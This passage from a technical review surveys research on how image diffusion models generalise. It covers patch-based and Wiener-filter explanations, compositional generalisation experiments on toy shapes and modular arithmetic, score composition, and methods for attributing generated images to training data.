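For close neighbours with $\rho=0.9$, this ratio is about 0.05 at a noise level of 0.1 and about 0.76 at a noise level of 1. The neighbour's value helps more when the noise is strong because the pixel's own value is less reliable. For a distant pixel with $\rho=0.1$, the ratio is only 0.05 even at noise level 1. A window that widens with noise therefore follows from the statistics of photographs, whereas Kamb and Ganguli had to fit this widening.

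The statistical explanation also predicts that locality should fail when distant pixels are strongly correlated, as the two eyes are in centred photographs of faces. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models* (2025), another version of the same paper, reports that a network trained on such photographs was sensitive to distant pixels, in patterns that followed correlations such as the one between the eyes.

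Lukoianov and colleagues then combine the two ideas. They use the Wiener filter to decide which input pixels matter for each output pixel, then average the training images, weighting each by how well it matches the input at those pixels. So they still accept averages over training patches and reject only the view that convolutions determine the patches' shape.

### Why different theories predict the same pictures

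Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, showed that all these patch methods are special cases of one formula. The methods differ in which pixels they compare, how they combine the estimates and which training patches they include. The three researchers reimplemented each method and ran it from 1,000 starting noises against a U-Net with attention. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

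| Denoiser | $r^2$ (higher is better) | Squared error × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, flexible patches | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Ideal denoiser | −0.14 | 17.90 |

By $r^2$, the Wiener filter beats every patch method in the table. It contains no pieces of anything, only the average training image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. By squared error, two of the patch methods do better than the filter, and the copy-detection network in the 2024 study also favoured patches, giving 0.55 for the patch denoiser and 0.34 for a denoiser of the Wiener type. The ranking depends on the measure, and on neither measure here does any patch method come close to the second network. (The scores are not comparable with Kamb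 and Ganguli's own, which came from different networks and apparently a more lenient measure.)

Niedoba and colleagues then improved the flexible patches by letting the comparison and combination weights take any positive value and training them to imitate a network. Adding pictures generated by the same network to the set of training images raised $r^2$ to 0.76, but the method's predictions then no longer came from the training images alone. Its pictures still looked much like those of the untuned version, with the same fine-grained artefacts and lack of overall coherence.

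A score of 0.93 between two separately trained networks helps explain why rival theories do similarly well. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports more generally that networks of different designs, trained on the same images and started from the same noise, produce nearly identical pictures. The training data thus largely determine what a good denoiser does. Any theory that captures the main features of photographs, such as smooth regions and typical layouts, will predict much of the output, even if it is wrong about how the network produces it.

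In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) modelled how distant parts of a picture become related at the start of generation. Their equation, which describes Brownian motion, depends on the training data only through a few numbers. It matched the behaviour of small convolutional networks trained on digits and on a toy dataset. An accurate description of the early steps therefore need not include individual patches.

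The network's size is another reason not to take the mosaic literally. Applying the formula to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images means comparing each window with about 51 million patches. Those images take up about 154 million bytes, while Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet has roughly 3.5 million parameters, or 14 million bytes at 32 bits each. The network could store the patches only in heavily compressed form, so it must be computing something that gives nearly the same answers as the search through patches. Kamb and Ganguli describe their theory as mechanistically interpretable, and the formula certainly is, but it describes the trained network's behaviour very well without describing the steps inside.

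The theories predict different results for the black and white images. The pixels within each image are perfectly correlated, so a Wiener filter would produce flat grey pictures of any shade. The patch formula would produce black and white patterns, and the ideal denoiser would produce only the two originals. To test the theories on photographs, one could train a network on artificial images with the same average and correlations as the photographs but none of their patches. If the network behaved like a Wiener filter, it would produce the same pictures as one trained on the photographs, but if it behaved like the patch formula, it would not.

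### Does locality come from the network or from the images?

To find out, one can change the images and keep the network design, or change the design and keep the images.

Lukoianov and colleagues edited the pixel statistics of the training set so slightly that people could not see the difference, then trained a network on the edited images. By choosing the edits, they could make the network sensitive to arbitrary patterns of distant pixels. This shows that the architecture alone does not determine which pixels influence a network's output.

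Convolutional networks usually treat everything beyond the edge of a picture as zeros, which lets them detect where pixels near the edge are. Kamb and Ganguli instead let the filters wrap around, so that the left edge continues at the right, and trained the ResNet again on handwritten digits. Its pictures became more like textures and less like digits. The pictures from the matching version of the formula also became more like textures, and the formula's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the ideal denoiser. The training images were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the architecture.

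Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment with rearranged faces, described in the previous section, also counts against a purely statistical explanation. Their convolutional network did much worse on the rearranged faces than on the originals, whereas a Wiener filter would work equally well on both.

Both explanations are partly right. The statistics of the images determine which pixels are worth using, and the architecture limits which pixels a network can easily use. For ordinary photographs these are nearly the same pixels, so separating the two causes required altered images and altered networks. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) also considers both causes likely.

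### Large generators with text prompts

There is little evidence for patch mosaics in the generators that people actually use. The 2026 comparison by Niedoba and colleagues covered attention U-Nets and pictures of up to 64×64 pixels, without text prompts. The datasets generally had a single subject per picture, and the researchers warn that more complex images may need further advances. Only the 2024 study tested transformers directly, again on CIFAR-10.

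*Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports replacing all of Stable Diffusion's self-attention with a version limited to a window 13 positions wide. The generator still made coherent, good-looking images. This suggests that long-range attention is not needed in every layer, but it does not show that each part of the finished picture depends only on a small patch. Stable Diffusion's U-Net shrinks the 64×64 latent of a 512-pixel image to as little as 8×8, and a 13-position window is wider than that whole grid.

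Applying the patch formula itself to Stable Diffusion would take a great deal of computation. With 160 million training images and 4,096 positions in each latent, each window would have to be compared with about 650 billion patches. The patches would also not be pieces of a picture in the ordinary sense, because each position in the latent summarises a block of 8×8 pixels.

Text prompts are a harder problem for the formula than the computation it requires. Kamb and Ganguli's labelled datasets had a few broad classes, and their formula handled a label by averaging only over patches from training images in that class. The equivalent for a text prompt would be to use only training images with a matching caption. If no caption matches, as might happen with an unusual combination of animal, place and activity, there are no patches to average, but a text-to-image generator still produces a picture.

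## Are images made by combining learned concepts?

A generator can draw something that no training caption mentions. The usual explanation is that it learns the parts of a prompt separately, such as what an astronaut looks like and what riding looks like, and can then combine them in new ways.

### What counts as a new combination

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe a picture by a list of attribute values, such as (circle, red, large). The distance between two lists is the number of values that differ:

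$$d(c,c')=\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i\neq c'_i]$$

A combination is new if it differs from every combination in the training set in at least one value, such as colour or shape. Compositional generalisation means drawing a new combination correctly when each of its values occurred somewhere in training. If a model was trained on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, a blue triangle is a fair test, but a green circle is not, because green did not occur in training.

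Interpolation means producing a value of a single attribute that lies between trained values. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, so drawing a radius of 12.5 required interpolation and drawing 25 required extrapolation. Retrieval means returning a rare training image that already shows the requested combination of concepts, perhaps with small changes. A retrieved picture can look just like a composed one, so telling them apart requires knowing what was in the training set.

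For large generators, nobody knows well enough which things appear together in the training images, even when the data are public. Captions leave out much of what pictures show, so searching every caption would not prove that two things never appear together. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real datasets in general.

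Suppose a generator draws a convincing astronaut riding a horse. It may have adapted an illustration that shows exactly this, or taken a typical picture of a jockey and changed the clothes. It may also represent astronauts, horses and riding separately and have combined them. The picture fits all of these explanations. (The prompt has been a standard demonstration for years, so recent web collections probably contain generated pictures of it.)

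*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* describes a model, trained on a known Flickr dataset, that drew a cow jumping over a candlestick. That scene did not occur in the data, so the model could not have retrieved it whole, but it could still have adapted a picture of some other jump.

### Training with combinations held out

Researchers can avoid the problem by making the training images themselves. Okawa and colleagues drew single shapes that were large or small, red or blue, and circles or triangles, which gives eight combinations. They trained a U-Net on 5,000 pictures of four combinations, which were large red circles and the three that differ from these in one attribute. Of the four held-out combinations, small blue triangles differ from the nearest training combination in two attributes, and the other three differ in one. The network received the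 attributes as zeros and ones, so no text encoder could cause an error.

The network began to draw the combinations at distance 1 correctly after about 20 passes through the training data, and small blue triangles after about 40. Before that, it often got the shape and size right but used red, the most common colour in training. So a diffusion model can produce a combination that was not in its training data.

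Okawa and colleagues explain the late success by multiplication, because a small blue triangle needs the right shape, size and colour at once. If a network gets each attribute right half the time, independently, only one picture in eight is entirely right. At 90% for each attribute, the figure is 73%. In their simple model, a network has a probability $p$ of acquiring each ability in a time step and never loses it. The probability that it has all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps is

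$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p=0.01$, this reaches one half after about 69 steps for one ability and about 157 steps for three.

However, the multiplication comes partly from how the pictures were scored. Okawa and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that three probes assigned to the correct shape, size and colour. An additive score rose more smoothly. In their main example the delay came mostly from colour, so the result is better evidence that the weakest ability limits the combination than it is for the exact formula.

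The abilities are also not always independent. When trained on a less helpful set of four combinations, the network associated small size with triangles and drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on one of the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the network had already learned.

### How many combinations a network needs

Jeong and colleagues argue that earlier successes with single objects depended on dense coverage, because attributes such as colour varied continuously and the networks saw many combinations. Sethi and colleagues measured the effect of coverage directly by varying how many of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours a network saw, while keeping the total number of images fixed. Seeing more combinations raised accuracy on the held-out ones, but seeing more images of each combination did not consistently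 help. With 75% of the combinations and 10,000 images in training, the networks drew every held-out combination correctly.

In further runs, accuracy on held-out combinations was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. This may be because a network that has seen triangles in only two colours can learn its training examples by treating "red triangle" as a single concept.

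Scenes with several objects are harder. Jeong and colleagues made scenes from ten colours of sphere and ten colours of cube, and similar sets that paired colour with number or with relative position. They trained networks on up to 100,000 images, holding out between none and 80% of the pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell as they held out more, least for colour and most for position. Wrong colours were usually similar to the right ones and wrong counts were usually off by one, but wrong positions showed no clear pattern. Networks that had learned the concept of position separately from colour should at least have placed objects close to the right position.

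Asking for values outside the training range reveals further connections between attributes. Sethi and colleagues trained one network on size, position, shape and colour together. When they asked for an unfamiliar size, the network still produced the other three attributes with perfect accuracy. When they asked for an unfamiliar position, colour accuracy stayed at 100% but shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, even though the requested shapes were familiar. The network evidently handled colour separately, but did not handle position and shape separately from each other.

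Chance in training can also affect how a network generalises. Ten networks with the same design were trained on the same arrows, pointing between 45° and 315°, and differed only in their random seeds. Four drew arrows at all the missing angles with an average error below 2°, while three failed badly near 0°.

### Abilities that a prompt does not reveal

A network can also gain the ability to draw a combination before an ordinary prompt produces it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and tested them on small blue circles. Early in training, the networks responded to this request with something close to one of the training combinations. Which one depended on whether the pictures differed more in colour or in size.

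Across five training runs, ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 steps in some and never worked in others. Park and colleagues then tried stronger requests on copies of the networks saved during training. One method exaggerated the colour in the input, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Another added the component for "blue" to the vector that carries the request inside the network. Both methods produced small blue circles in every run from about 6,000 steps onward, and neither worked much earlier.

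Park and colleagues also tested whether the network could answer ordinary requests. This matters because success with an exaggerated request may not show an ability to answer an ordinary one. They took the part of a finished network that processes the request and put it into copies of the same network from earlier in training. These copies could then draw small blue circles from an ordinary request, starting at about the same point in training as with the exaggerated requests. So the rest of the network had already learned to draw them but lacked a good connection to the input.

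Park and colleagues found the same with photographs of celebrities. A network trained without pictures of women in hats never produced one from a prompt in two million training steps, but it did when the researchers intervened on its activations. Incomplete captions can cause such failures. When they removed the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles, networks took longer to learn to draw blue triangles. When the word was always missing, the networks drew red triangles instead. Park and colleagues suggest that a generator asked for a yellow strawberry may draw a red one for the same reason, since captions seldom mention that a strawberry is red.

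A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a generator lacks an ability. But these interventions don't show how the network combines size and colour.

### When adding two concepts works

One way to combine concepts is to run a denoiser once for each concept and add the results, and this method has an exact theory. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) used it to make combinations more complex than those in training. The method works with the score, the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture $z$ raises its probability fastest. If $D$ is the ideal denoiser for a distribution, the score at noise level $\sigma$ is $(D(z,\sigma)-z)/\sigma^2$.

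If $s_b$ is the score for a background and $s_i$ the score for concept $i$, the combined score is

$$s = s_b+\sum_i (s_i-s_b)$$

Each term in the sum is the change that one concept makes to the background. Guidance uses the same construction with a single concept and exaggerates the change.

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) defines a combination of concepts as correct if the aspect of the picture each concept controls looks as it would with that concept alone. The paper proves that adding scores achieves this when each concept changes only its own set of pixels, the sets do not overlap, and pixels in different sets vary independently. Ordinary denoising then generates correct pictures, even if no training picture contained both concepts.

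A picture of two pixels shows a case that works. Let the background be black, written (0, 0). One concept is "an object on the left", (1, 0), and the other is "an object on the right", (0, 1). Each distribution contains only one picture, so its ideal denoiser returns that picture at every noise level. The same formula applies to the denoisers' estimates, so the combined estimate is

$$(0,0)+[(1,0)-(0,0)]+[(0,1)-(0,0)]=(1,1)$$

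This is a picture with two objects, which neither concept contains.

Now replace the black background with the average over all training pictures, as programs commonly do. Half of these pictures have an object on the left and half have one on the right. For a noisy picture that came from a left-hand object with probability $w$, the background estimate is $(w, 1-w)$. The combined estimate becomes

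$$(1,0)+(0,1)-(w,1-w)=(1-w,\ w)$$

The two values always add up to 1, so there is not enough brightness for two objects. If the left pixel is brighter, $w$ is above one half and the formula dims it. Over many small denoising steps, both pixels settle at half brightness, and neither object appears properly.

Bradley and colleagues found the same contrast in rendered scenes of simple solid objects. Adding scores placed several objects correctly when the background was empty, though the results got worse as the number of objects grew, partly because objects cast shadows on one another. The method failed completely, often producing no objects, when the background was the average of the single-object scenes. The average worked better as a background when the training scenes contained up to five objects in random places, because adding one more object to a cluttered scene changes the rest of it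 very little. This may explain why the method often works with ordinary photographs.

The theory also allows concepts such as style or clothing to control separate features, even though they don't have pixels of their own. In SDXL, adding "photo of a dog" to "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Adding "photo of a dog" to "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, as expected, because both phrases control the subject. Even when the features are separate, the theory guarantees only that a correct combined distribution exists. The denoising steps may still fail to reach it, as Bradley and colleagues found with some pairs of colours. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that standard diffusion models have trouble more generally with combining concepts when the result lies outside the distributions being combined.

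### Combining concepts in a single run

A prompt with two concepts normally goes through the network in one run, and nothing forces the network to treat the concepts separately. *Local Mechanisms* tested whether networks do so anyway by training them on scenes of one to three objects, then asking them for scenes with more. A network that received the objects' positions on a grid could place up to seven objects, while one that received the same positions as a list could place no more than three.

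The network that succeeded used mainly the nearby positions when it denoised each part of the picture. The one that failed also used distant positions, or ignored all positions. When the experimenter forced this kind of network to work locally, it could place up to nine objects. This is good evidence that the successful network succeeded because it treated the objects separately.

The evidence from SDXL is weaker. When asked for a dog on the left, a horse in the middle and a cat on the right, SDXL rarely placed all three correctly, and each word had much the same influence everywhere in the picture. Its activations only partly separate different kinds of concept. The changes caused by two concepts had an average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.41 to 0.47 when both belonged to the same category, such as animals or art styles, and 0.27 to 0.33 when they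 came from different categories. Fully separate concepts in the theory's sense would give 0 between categories.

### From local parts to whole scenes

Real pictures have parts within parts. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied this with an artificial grammar, in which a symbol expands into a short string of symbols, each of those expands again, and so on. The network saw only the final strings. If each level has $v$ symbols and each symbol has $m$ possible expansions, the number of training examples needed to learn the rules up to level $\ell$ grows roughly as

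$$P_\ell \sim v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

If the grammar has eight symbols, each of which can expand into any of four pairs, and three levels of expansion, it allows 131,072 strings. By the formula, a network needs only 2,048 training examples, up to a constant factor. It can learn to produce far more combinations than it has seen because it learns that different expansions of the same symbol are interchangeable. Favero and colleagues found that their networks' activations became insensitive to such substitutions as the training set grew.

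Networks learned the low-level rules first because those rules need the fewest examples. With too little data, they produced strings that were correct over short stretches but made no sense as a whole. When Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net on ImageNet photographs, it similarly produced textures first, then object-like parts, and later coherent scenes. A generator may therefore draw excellent fur long before it can draw a plausible fox, and its ability to combine small parts is weak evidence that it can combine whole objects. The formula comes from strings of symbols, and no one has shown that photographs follow a grammar of this kind.

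### Learning a rule instead of a combination

When a network combines "small" and "blue", both can remain recognisable in the picture, but following a rule can require an output that resembles neither input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of the letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. The network received two letters and had to draw the letter for the sum of their numbers, with counting starting again from 0 after 22. For example, F is 5 and U is 20, so the answer is 25 − 23 = 2, which is C.

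They held out a tenth of the pairs, and if they held out F and U, they also held out U and F. Copying or blending the nearest cases would fail. F with T gives B and F with V gives D, but a blend of B and D is not the C that F with U should give. Like the modular addition network mentioned earlier, this one memorised first. Its accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance long after it had learned the training pairs, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

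Even this doesn't prove that the network adds, because every row of the addition table contains each letter exactly once, so a system could fill many of the gaps by elimination. Kim and colleagues therefore looked inside the network, a single-layer diffusion transformer, and found that it represented each number as positions on circles, like the hands of several clocks. For a number $a$, the activations followed $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/23$, mainly for $k$ = 1, 3, 7 and 9. Adding 23 to $a$ brings every hand back to the same position, so the numbers start again after 22.

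The next stage of the network contained products of these terms. If the two numbers correspond to the angles $\alpha=w_k a$ and $\beta=w_k b$ on one of the clocks, their sum corresponds to $\alpha+\beta$, and the rule for adding angles requires such products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

For the four frequencies, this identity and the corresponding one for the sine accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation in the relevant activations. They accounted for at most 1% for the other frequencies.

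Kim and colleagues could check the finding because the correct sum is known for every pair, and earlier work on other transformers had already found this method of computing it. They knew which products to look for and which signs those products should have, so the network could have failed the test. The match is still a correlation. It would be stronger evidence if changing the clock positions made the network produce the predicted wrong letter.

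The single-layer design failed when each letter had 256 different handwritten pictures, until Kim and colleagues added a stage that first sorted the pictures by letter. It then reached 94% on held-out pairs. They also interrupted the denoising and substituted a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The network could correct the letter if the swap came early, but from step 20 of 50 it never did and cleaned up the wrong letter instead. So this network determines the letter in the early steps and draws it in the later ones.

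### From toy data to large generators

These experiments show that diffusion training can produce networks that combine attributes and networks that compute a rule, but not how often this happens in a large generator. Okawa and colleagues compare their small networks to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which help researchers form hypotheses but don't support direct conclusions about people.

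The effect of coverage is the finding most likely to carry over to large generators. Jeong and colleagues found the same effect in more realistic scenes, with ten kinds of object that partly hid one another. As they held out more pairs of objects from training, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, and the networks often drew only one of the two objects. If the same holds for large generators, they should combine familiar things well when each has appeared in many different settings, and badly when one has nearly always appeared in the same setting.

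The order of difficulty may not carry over to larger generators. Position was the hardest attribute to recombine in these small networks, but Nucleus-Image scores higher on position than on counting, perhaps because its training data contain most of the layouts in the test. Counting seems to be a persistent problem. After Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on 1,500 captioned images for each task, its placement of objects improved but its counting got worse, even though the training error fell. Among eight released generators that Sethi and colleagues tested, the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time, and none followed a requested size.

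The numbers of training steps and examples certainly don't carry over from the small networks to large generators. The small networks mostly received exact codes for each attribute, whereas a large generator receives vectors from a text encoder that may already have separated or confused the concepts. The modular arithmetic result is the hardest to extend, because it depended on comparing the activations with a known formula, and there is no such formula for an image of an astronaut riding a horse.

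## Can an image be traced to the training data behind it?

A generator that produces an astronaut on a horse learned what astronauts look like from its training images, whether it retrieved the picture or composed it. An artist or a court may want to know which images those were. Resemblance is an unreliable guide because a training image can look like the output without having influenced it. Researchers therefore define attribution by asking whether the picture would have come out differently if a particular item had been missing from the training set.

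Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write the effect of item $i$ as

$$\Delta_i=V(x;\theta_{D\setminus i})-V(x;\theta_D)$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the generator's parameters after training on the whole dataset $D$, and $\theta_{D\setminus i}$ for its parameters after training without item $i$. $V$ is any number that describes how the generator treats the picture $x$, such as its error when denoising $x$.

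An exact answer requires retraining the generator once for each training item, leaving that item out. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) retrained a small generator without each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, which took about 207 hours, or roughly 20 hours per network. At that rate, retraining without each of the 50,000 training images, one run after another, would take more than a century.

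### Estimating the effect of a removal

An influence function estimates the effect from the finished network alone:

$$I_i=g_V^{T}\,H^{-1}g_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ lists how the error on item $i$ changes with each parameter. $H$, a table of second derivatives, describes how steeply the total training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Together they give an estimate of how the parameters would shift if item $i$ were left out of training, and $g_V$ converts this shift into a change in $V$.

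Suppose a model has one parameter, and training sets it to the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4. Without the 10, the mean would be 2.5, a change of −1.5. If the error for each number is half the squared distance, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and $H$, the second derivative of the total error, is 5. The estimated change is therefore −6/5 = −1.2, which is fairly close to the true change and requires no retraining.

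Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser has 860 million parameters, so $H$ would have about $7\times10^{17}$ entries. A method called TRAK makes the calculation feasible by compressing each gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual training error is still a poor basis for the gradients, because it varies with the noise in each sample. D-TRAK replaces that error with the squared size of the network's output. This gives steadier scores, but training doesn't minimise that quantity, so the scores are only loosely connected to the original what-if question.

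Other methods make a network forget something and then measure the damage. In MUCS, which Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, a copy of the generator learns to do badly at denoising the generated picture. It also continues to train on the ordinary data, so that it doesn't lose its other abilities. Training images on which the copy has become worse then get high scores. If $L_1$ is the original network's error on a training image and $L_2$ is the copy's, the score is essentially the average over many noise samples of

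$$\frac{L_2-L_1}{L_2+L_1}$$

An error that rises from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a score of 0.2, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives only about 0.05. Both networks must receive the same noise, because random differences in noise can hide the effect.

MUCS reverses the original question by removing the generated picture and looking for effects on the training images. Serrà and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that the training images caused the picture, but they rely on earlier experiments in which the effects in the two directions were correlated.

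### Checking the estimates by retraining

To test the scores, Serrà and colleagues generated 20 pictures and used each method to pick the 2% of training images with the highest influence scores for each picture. They removed all of these images at once, up to 40% of the training set, retrained the generator from scratch and started it from the same noise. They ran this test six times for each method and compared the results with random removal.

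The scores below give the probability that removing the training images a method picked changed a picture more than removing random ones did, averaged over four measures of similarity. A method no better than random would score 0.5. DAS is a gradient-based method that compares the network's predictions instead of its errors. The CLIP method picks the training images that most resemble the output.

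| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
| CLIP resemblance | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |

MUCS clearly finds images that matter. On captioned photographs, however, the two gradient-based methods did no better than comparing pictures by resemblance. Resemblance takes seconds per picture, while the gradient-based methods took more than 100 minutes and MUCS took 57, even on a powerful processor and with pictures of only 64×64 pixels.

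Another weakness of the test is that the researchers removed the training images chosen for all 20 pictures together, so a picture may have changed because of images chosen for a different one. This favours no particular method, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

Randomly removing 40% of the data hardly changed the generated pictures, so most training images are dispensable for any given output. Since 2% of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, even the best score in the table shows only that a large set of images matters when removed together, not that any single image does.

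### Groups and concepts

Artists and companies usually want to know about a body of work rather than a single file. Adding up the scores of the individual images may give the wrong answer. In the example of the five numbers, removing the 4 leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2, not 1.5.

GUDA therefore estimates the effect of a whole group directly. Murata and colleagues make one copy of the generator for each group and train it to forget that group. For an unconditional generator, they add noise to an image from the group and train the copy to denoise it as the ideal denoiser for nearby images outside the group would. The group's score is the difference between the generated picture's probability under the original network and under the copy, estimated using a standard lower bound.

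Murata and colleagues compared GUDA with retraining the network on CIFAR-10, leaving out one class at a time. For 2,048 generated pictures, GUDA's most influential class matched retraining's 72.7% of the time, and GUDA took about two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. The match rate was 71.6% for DAS, 66.2% for resemblance, 60.9% for D-TRAK, and 11.8% for TRAK, where guessing would give 10%. GUDA was much worse at ranking the less influential classes, and its rank correlation with retraining over all ten classes was only 0.27.

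In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 artistic styles, GUDA identified the same most influential style as the reference networks for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for resemblance. The reference networks all started from the released Stable Diffusion and were trained further on different sets of styles. The experiment can therefore show the effect of removing a style from that further training, but not from the web images used to train the released model.

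When a generator draws Pikachu in pencil, the character's owner cares only about the training images behind Pikachu, not those behind the pencil style. Concept-TRAK takes the difference between the network's outputs for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", and searches for training images that would push the network's output in that direction.

Park, Lai and colleagues tested this on a generator trained on blue circles, red circles and blue triangles. When it generated a red triangle, they ranked the training images separately for shape and colour. Of the top ten images in each ranking, 80% of those for shape were triangles and 90% of those for colour were red. D-TRAK gives only one ranking for the whole picture, and its top-ranked images were all triangles, none of them red. In a very similar experiment with the same missing combination, Zhang and colleagues found that D-TRAK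 was nearly perfect on colour and almost always wrong on shape. A single ranking evidently can't trace both shape and colour, and small differences in the set-up may determine which one it traces.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CADT, compares the generated picture with each training image by how the model's activations respond to a concept over successive denoising steps. It found the right shape 92% of the time and the right colour 94% of the time. On paintings in five styles, its top match had the right style for 90% of the pictures but the right object for only 30%.

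These tests check whether the top-ranked images contain the concept, not whether the generator needed them, so a program that only searched for red things would score perfectly on colour. Zhang and colleagues can calculate exactly how removing one training image's entry from their comparison would change the result, but they note that this differs from deleting the image and retraining the generator.

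Park, Lai and colleagues also used a benchmark with a known cause. They taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 a new word from a few example pictures, without changing the network's parameters, and then searched for those examples among 100,000 web images. On 48 test cases, ordinary TRAK scored 0.04 for finding the examples among the top ten results, and Concept-TRAK scored 0.955. The result is impressive, but the new word's meaning came entirely from a handful of pictures, whereas in ordinary training thousands of pictures may teach the same thing.

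### A generator from which data can be removed

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether any single training item is responsible for a given output. They avoided both retraining and approximation by building a generator from many separate denoisers. Each denoiser trains on a different part of the data, and the generator averages their estimates at every denoising step. To remove an item, the researchers switch off every denoiser that trained on it and generate the picture again from the same noise. The remaining denoisers never trained on the item, so it cannot have influenced their parameters.

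It is hard to remove one item without also removing others. Dai and Gifford give each item a code, a row of zeros and ones that specifies which denoisers train on it. Every code is different, but all have the same number of ones.

Four denoisers are enough for six items if each item goes to a different pair of them. Suppose item A goes to denoisers 1 and 2, and the other five items go to the pairs 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4. Removing A means dropping denoisers 1 and 2, and each of the other items went to at least one of the two that remain. This always works if every item goes to the same number of denoisers and no two items have the same code, meaning the same set of denoisers. If every denoiser that trained on item B had also trained on item A, the two items would have the same code.

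The number of possible codes grows quickly. Twelve denoisers, with each item going to six, give

$$\binom{12}{6}=924$$

codes, which is enough to remove any one of 744 artists. Retraining would take 745 networks, one for the full data and one for each missing artist. Thirty-three denoisers would provide codes for more than a billion items. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier account of the work, actually used 24 denoisers for a collection of 1,336 artworks by 744 artists and 22 for most other datasets.

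The ensembles' images were about as good as those from single networks trained on the same data, but they were blurrier when the training set was small.

### How far one removal can change a picture

For each generated picture $y$, Dai and Gifford removed every unit of training data in turn and recorded the largest change. They call this the counterfactual radius:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

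Here $y_{-i}$ is the picture the ensemble generates without unit $i$, and $d$ is a distance between pictures. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the picture.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothes, small photographs, faces and art. In 16 ensembles, a unit was a single image. In six, it was all the images of one person, and in the other two, it was all the works of one artist. They calculated the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble.

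The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly as a power law. Training-set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when distance was measured in pixels ($R^2=0.85$), and for 59% when OpenCLIP was used to compare meaning. The radius shrank even though the maximum covers more removals in a larger set, which on its own would tend to make the radius grow.

Each removal also takes out a smaller share of a larger training set. To check whether this explained the decline in radius, Dai and Gifford divided each set of handwritten digits into 96 units, whatever the set's size, so that every removal took out about 1% of the data. The radius still fell as the sets grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell when the ensembles trained on each image the same number of times, and when the ensembles generated faces from text prompts.

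The ensemble itself could distort the measurement. Usually about half the denoisers train on any given item, so removing it switches off half the ensemble. With little data, the denoisers may have memorised different images and disagree with one another. Switching off half of them would then change the picture whichever item the researchers removed, which would exaggerate the radius. Averaging also dilutes anything one denoiser learns from a single item, which reduces the radius.

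Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test by ordinary retraining. They trained one generator on 256 images of digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each one repeatedly, leaving out a different image each time, for a total of 1,282 networks. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This rules out the ensemble as the whole explanation, though the test covered only tiny pictures of digits and a fourfold increase in data.

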